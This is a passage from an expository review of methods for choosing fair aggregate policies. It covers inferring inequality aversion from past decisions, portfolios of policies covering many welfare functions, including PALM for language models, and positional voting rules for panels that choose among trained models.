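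These rates are worst-case bounds, and the numbers of comparisons they require are too large to plan with. For 18 people with known weights and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible only after about 4 million comparisons.

The guarantee also covers predictions of future choices, not the value of p. Every α between 0.50 and 11.2 correctly predicts the choice of B, so a learned value can predict an official's usual decisions but fail on a new kind of decision. This matters because Pardeshi and colleagues suggest imitating successful decision-makers in other domains.

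### Testing the method on food donations

Fitting p is difficult because the loss can have several local minima. Pardeshi and colleagues plot one pair of options whose ranking changes five times as p varies, and a gradient method can stop in the wrong interval. Their algorithm tries every p from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1 and uses gradient descent only to find the weights for each. This takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. The range corresponds to α from −2.5 to 4.5, so the search could not have returned the median α of 10.95 from the English health survey.

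The main experiments use data from a US nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Earlier researchers had learned from 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, how much each one values sending a donation to a given organization. Each stakeholder's utility depends on features such as travel time and local poverty.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated data rather than the nonprofit's own decisions. They chose a value of p and random weights, calculated the resulting welfare, added noise, and tested whether the algorithm could recover p and the weights. With welfare scores and p = 2.72, the learned values approached the true ones as the data grew and the noise fell. With comparisons and p = −1.62, or α = 2.62, the learned p varied more. The researchers suggest that changes in a negative p affect the loss less, and a second run with p = 1.62 gave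 steadier estimates. The exponent therefore seems harder to estimate for a decision-maker who dislikes inequality.

In a further test on artificial data, only 71% of the training comparisons on average had the correct label. When the weights were known, the learned function still predicted more than 93% of error-free comparisons correctly. These results show that the algorithm works when the decision-maker maximizes a power mean, but not whether any real decision-maker does so.

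### What past decisions cannot justify

Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitation raises ethical questions if the model is wrong, but argue that the axioms behind power means reduce this risk. But the axioms describe how a welfare function should behave, and an official may not follow them. For example, an official who guarantees every group at least 0.4 and then maximizes the average also chooses B, and the algorithm would still return a value of p.

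Bias can look like inequality aversion. An official who gives group 3 half of the weight, and splits the rest equally between the other groups, chooses B even at α = 0. An analyst can distinguish favoritism from concern for the worst-off only if the data include decisions in which some other group is worst off. Bias can also hide inequality aversion. An official with α = 2 who gives group 3 less than 10% of the weight chooses A, and an analyst who assumes equal weights would conclude that α is below 0.50. Learning the weights with an algorithm might reveal the bias, but a developer who then copied the learned function would repeat it.

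What a past choice shows about α also depends on which options were available. If A was too expensive to consider, choosing B over C shows only that α is below 11.2. Records of past decisions may not list the options that were ruled out. Negotiation can also distort the inference. Groups 1 and 2 like A best, group 3 likes C best, and B is everyone's second choice. If their representatives negotiated and settled on B, the inferred α reflects their relative power and may not match anyone's idea of fairness.

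Finally, the inferred range depends on the zero point of the utilities. If we add 1 to every utility in the running example, the choice of B implies an α between about 1.5 and 33. The food-donation utilities have this problem because the earlier researchers learned them from comparisons. A developer can reduce the problem by scoring the past decisions with the same reward models it will later use to train the policy, so that α at least fits the scale of those models.

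### Portfolios that cover every value

A portfolio is a small set of policies that contains, for each welfare function in some family, at least one nearly optimal policy. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, study the trade-off between a portfolio's size and how close to optimal it is guaranteed to be, in planning problems such as choosing where to build facilities. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning and to every power mean from the average to the minimum.

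Let θ be the approximation factor, a number between 0 and 1. (The original notation is α, but it is unrelated to inequality aversion.) A policy is good enough at a given p if its power mean is at least θ times the highest that any policy reaches at that p. A portfolio has factor θ if it contains a good enough policy for every p from −∞ to 1.

| Portfolio | Factor | Where it does worst |
|---|---|---|
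| A | 0.40 | maximin |
| C | 0.75 | α = 0 |
| A and C | 0.83 | α ≈ 1.3 |
| B | 0.90 | maximin |
| B and C | 0.925 | α = 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | – |

The algorithm builds a portfolio in three steps:

1. Find the best policy at p = −log K / log(1/θ), where K is the number of groups. At this p, no policy's minimum is less than θ times its power mean, so the best policy is also good enough at every lower p, including maximin.
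2. Search for a higher p up to which this policy remains good enough.
3. Find the best policy at the new p, add it to the portfolio, and repeat until the search reaches p = 1.

The second step works because a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's power mean at p = a is at least θ times the best possible power mean at p = b, where b is larger. At any p in between, the policy's power mean is at least its value at a, and the best possible power mean is at most its value at b, so the policy still achieves at least θ times the best possible.

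With θ = 0.9, the algorithm returns C and B for the running example. It leaves out A because B reaches 92.5% of A's average. Someone who saw only this portfolio would not learn that a policy with an average of 0.67 exists. With θ = 0.95, the algorithm returns all three policies.

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio's size grows at most in proportion to log R / log(1/θ), where R is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. Their proof implies a limit of roughly 1 + 2 log R / log(1/θ) policies, regardless of the number of groups. If R = 4.5, the limit is about 30 policies at θ = 0.9 and 300 at θ = 0.99.

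Both R and θ require utilities with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every utility raises the factor for policy A alone from 0.40 to 0.80, although the policy hasn't changed. A developer who uses raw reward scores could make any portfolio look good by adding a large enough constant.

The algorithm may need many more optimizations than it keeps policies, so Kim and colleagues propose a version that runs a fixed number of them. It starts with a low p and p = 1, then repeatedly splits the interval where the policy optimized for the lower end performs worst when evaluated at the upper end.

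Both versions were tested on three problems: sending aid to 12 groups of neighborhoods after a disaster, choosing which mothers in an Indian health program should get a call from a health worker, and running a taxi on four routes. The table gives the approximation factors. The version that takes less computation needs one optimization per policy.

| Task | Policies | Main algorithm | Its optimizations | Cheaper version | Random values of p |
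|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 | 0.889 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Two or three well-chosen policies cover most of the range in each task. However, the number of optimizations would be a serious obstacle for language models, because each one could require a full training run. In these experiments, each optimization meant finding the best policy in an existing collection.

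### Portfolios of language models

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, a method for language models. PALM covers every fixed set of weights on several rewards, with a KL penalty, but not power means. It lays out a grid of possible weights, trains a model only for weights where it cannot show that an existing model is good enough, and then removes redundant models.

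PALM can skip many training runs because the best achievable score for a given set of weights is a convex function of those weights. The best scores at two sets of weights therefore cap what any model could achieve at a mixture of the two. In one experiment with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 sets of weights, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five. The theoretical limit on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of rewards, whereas the limit for power means does not depend on the number of groups.

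When a developer combines expected rewards using a nonlinear welfare function, the best policy at any α is also the best policy for some fixed group weights, so it belongs to the family that PALM approximates. However, the approximation guarantee does not extend to nonlinear welfare. In the running example, for every set of fixed weights, at least one of A and C scores within 10.3% of the best policy, but at α = 1.33 both fall 17% short of B.

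The 2026 paper notes that guarantees for power means don't directly extend to fine-tuning language models. But the search over p should still work with a KL penalty, as long as the penalized scores stay positive. A policy's penalty doesn't depend on p, so its score still rises with p. Only the first step would need a small correction.

One of the paper's examples also gives a reason not to test evenly spaced values of α. On a question about killing rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as a model trained on only one of them. The weights PALM selected, 0.70 and 0.30, produced a clearly different answer.

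### Can one voting rule serve the whole range?

In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) study a similar problem for elections, where voters rank the options and nobody observes their utilities. They consider positional scoring rules, which give each option points according to its place in each ranking. Borda gives evenly spaced points, plurality gives a point only for first place, and veto gives a point for every place except last.

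They prove that, as the number of voters grows, the best rule for a given α gives the k-th place a score of

E[(U₍ₖ₎^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)],

or E[log U₍ₖ₎] when α = 1. Here U₍ₖ₎ is a voter's utility for their k-th favorite option. The result assumes that voters are independent and that no option is more popular than another in advance. With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0 at α = 0, which is Borda, and to 1, 0.67 and 0 at α = 1. As α grows, the best rule approaches veto if utilities stay above some positive minimum.

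In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, no standard rule came close to the best in every setting. Borda came close in one, where voters and options were random points in a cube and voters preferred nearby options. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons also ranks responses by Borda count. Pooling may therefore serve a wide range of α well when preferences have this kind of structure, but developers can't rely on it elsewhere.

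If the rule instead picks a winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores, plurality is best at every α under the same assumptions, because moving a voter's points from their second choice to their first helps that voter and, on average, doesn't affect the others. But Armstrong and Mattei found that random rules gained much less welfare than deterministic ones, so randomizing is a poor way to get one rule for the whole range.

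### Choosing an outcome instead of a number

A developer with several trained models can calculate which one ranks first at each α without further training. The best model changes only at certain values of α, called switching points, and between them the exact value of α doesn't affect which model is best. In the running example, a plot of the chosen policy's average and minimum against α would have three flat stretches, one for each policy.

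The people responsible can then choose among three outcomes without discussing α. This also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the estimated utilities. If group 3's utility under A turns out to be 0.25 instead of 0.20, the first switching point moves from 0.50 to 0.82. A developer who had fixed α at 0.6 would then get A instead of B, but a panel that had chosen B directly would keep it.

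The plot should also show every group's utility, because neither the average nor the minimum shows policy Y's benefit to group 2. The panel also needs sample responses, because a score of 0.45 means little by itself.

It is less clear who should choose. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper imagines the staff of a health organization comparing policies, and their 2026 paper imagines a developer inspecting candidates before release. A developer may have commercial reasons to favor some groups, and does not bear the consequences of the answers that group 3 gets. An automatic rule like APPA's switch to the average puts the decision in the training code. A panel with members from every group, a duty to publish its reasons and the power to reject all the options would be more accountable.

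But the panel's voting rule would reintroduce inequality aversion. Suppose each group has a third of the votes, and a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s points and a third place nothing. For every three voters, A gets 2 points, B gets 3s and C gets 1. Under Borda, where s = 0.5, A wins. B wins only if s is above 2/3, which corresponds to an α above 1 in the example with evenly spread utilities. The panel should therefore agree on its voting rule before it sees the options.

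Voters can also manipulate the result. With s = 0.8, B wins if everyone is honest. If group 1's members falsely rank B last, A wins instead, which they prefer. Armstrong and Mattei point out that random scoring rules give voters no reason to lie. But here random plurality would choose A two thirds of the time, C one third of the time, and never B, the compromise.

The developer can influence the result in even more ways. Leaving B off the list would force a choice between A and C. Adding 0.3 to all of group 3's scores would make the worst-off group under A appear to have 0.5. Redrawing the groups may be the least visible method. If groups 2 and 3 are equally large and the developer counts them as one, A gives the two remaining groups 0.9 and 0.55, B gives them 0.7 and 0.575, and C gives them 0.5 each. C is now worse for both groups than either A or B, and B overtakes A only when α exceeds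 about 6.2. An outside auditor could detect this by recalculating the switching points with smaller groups, if the developer has kept the original labels.
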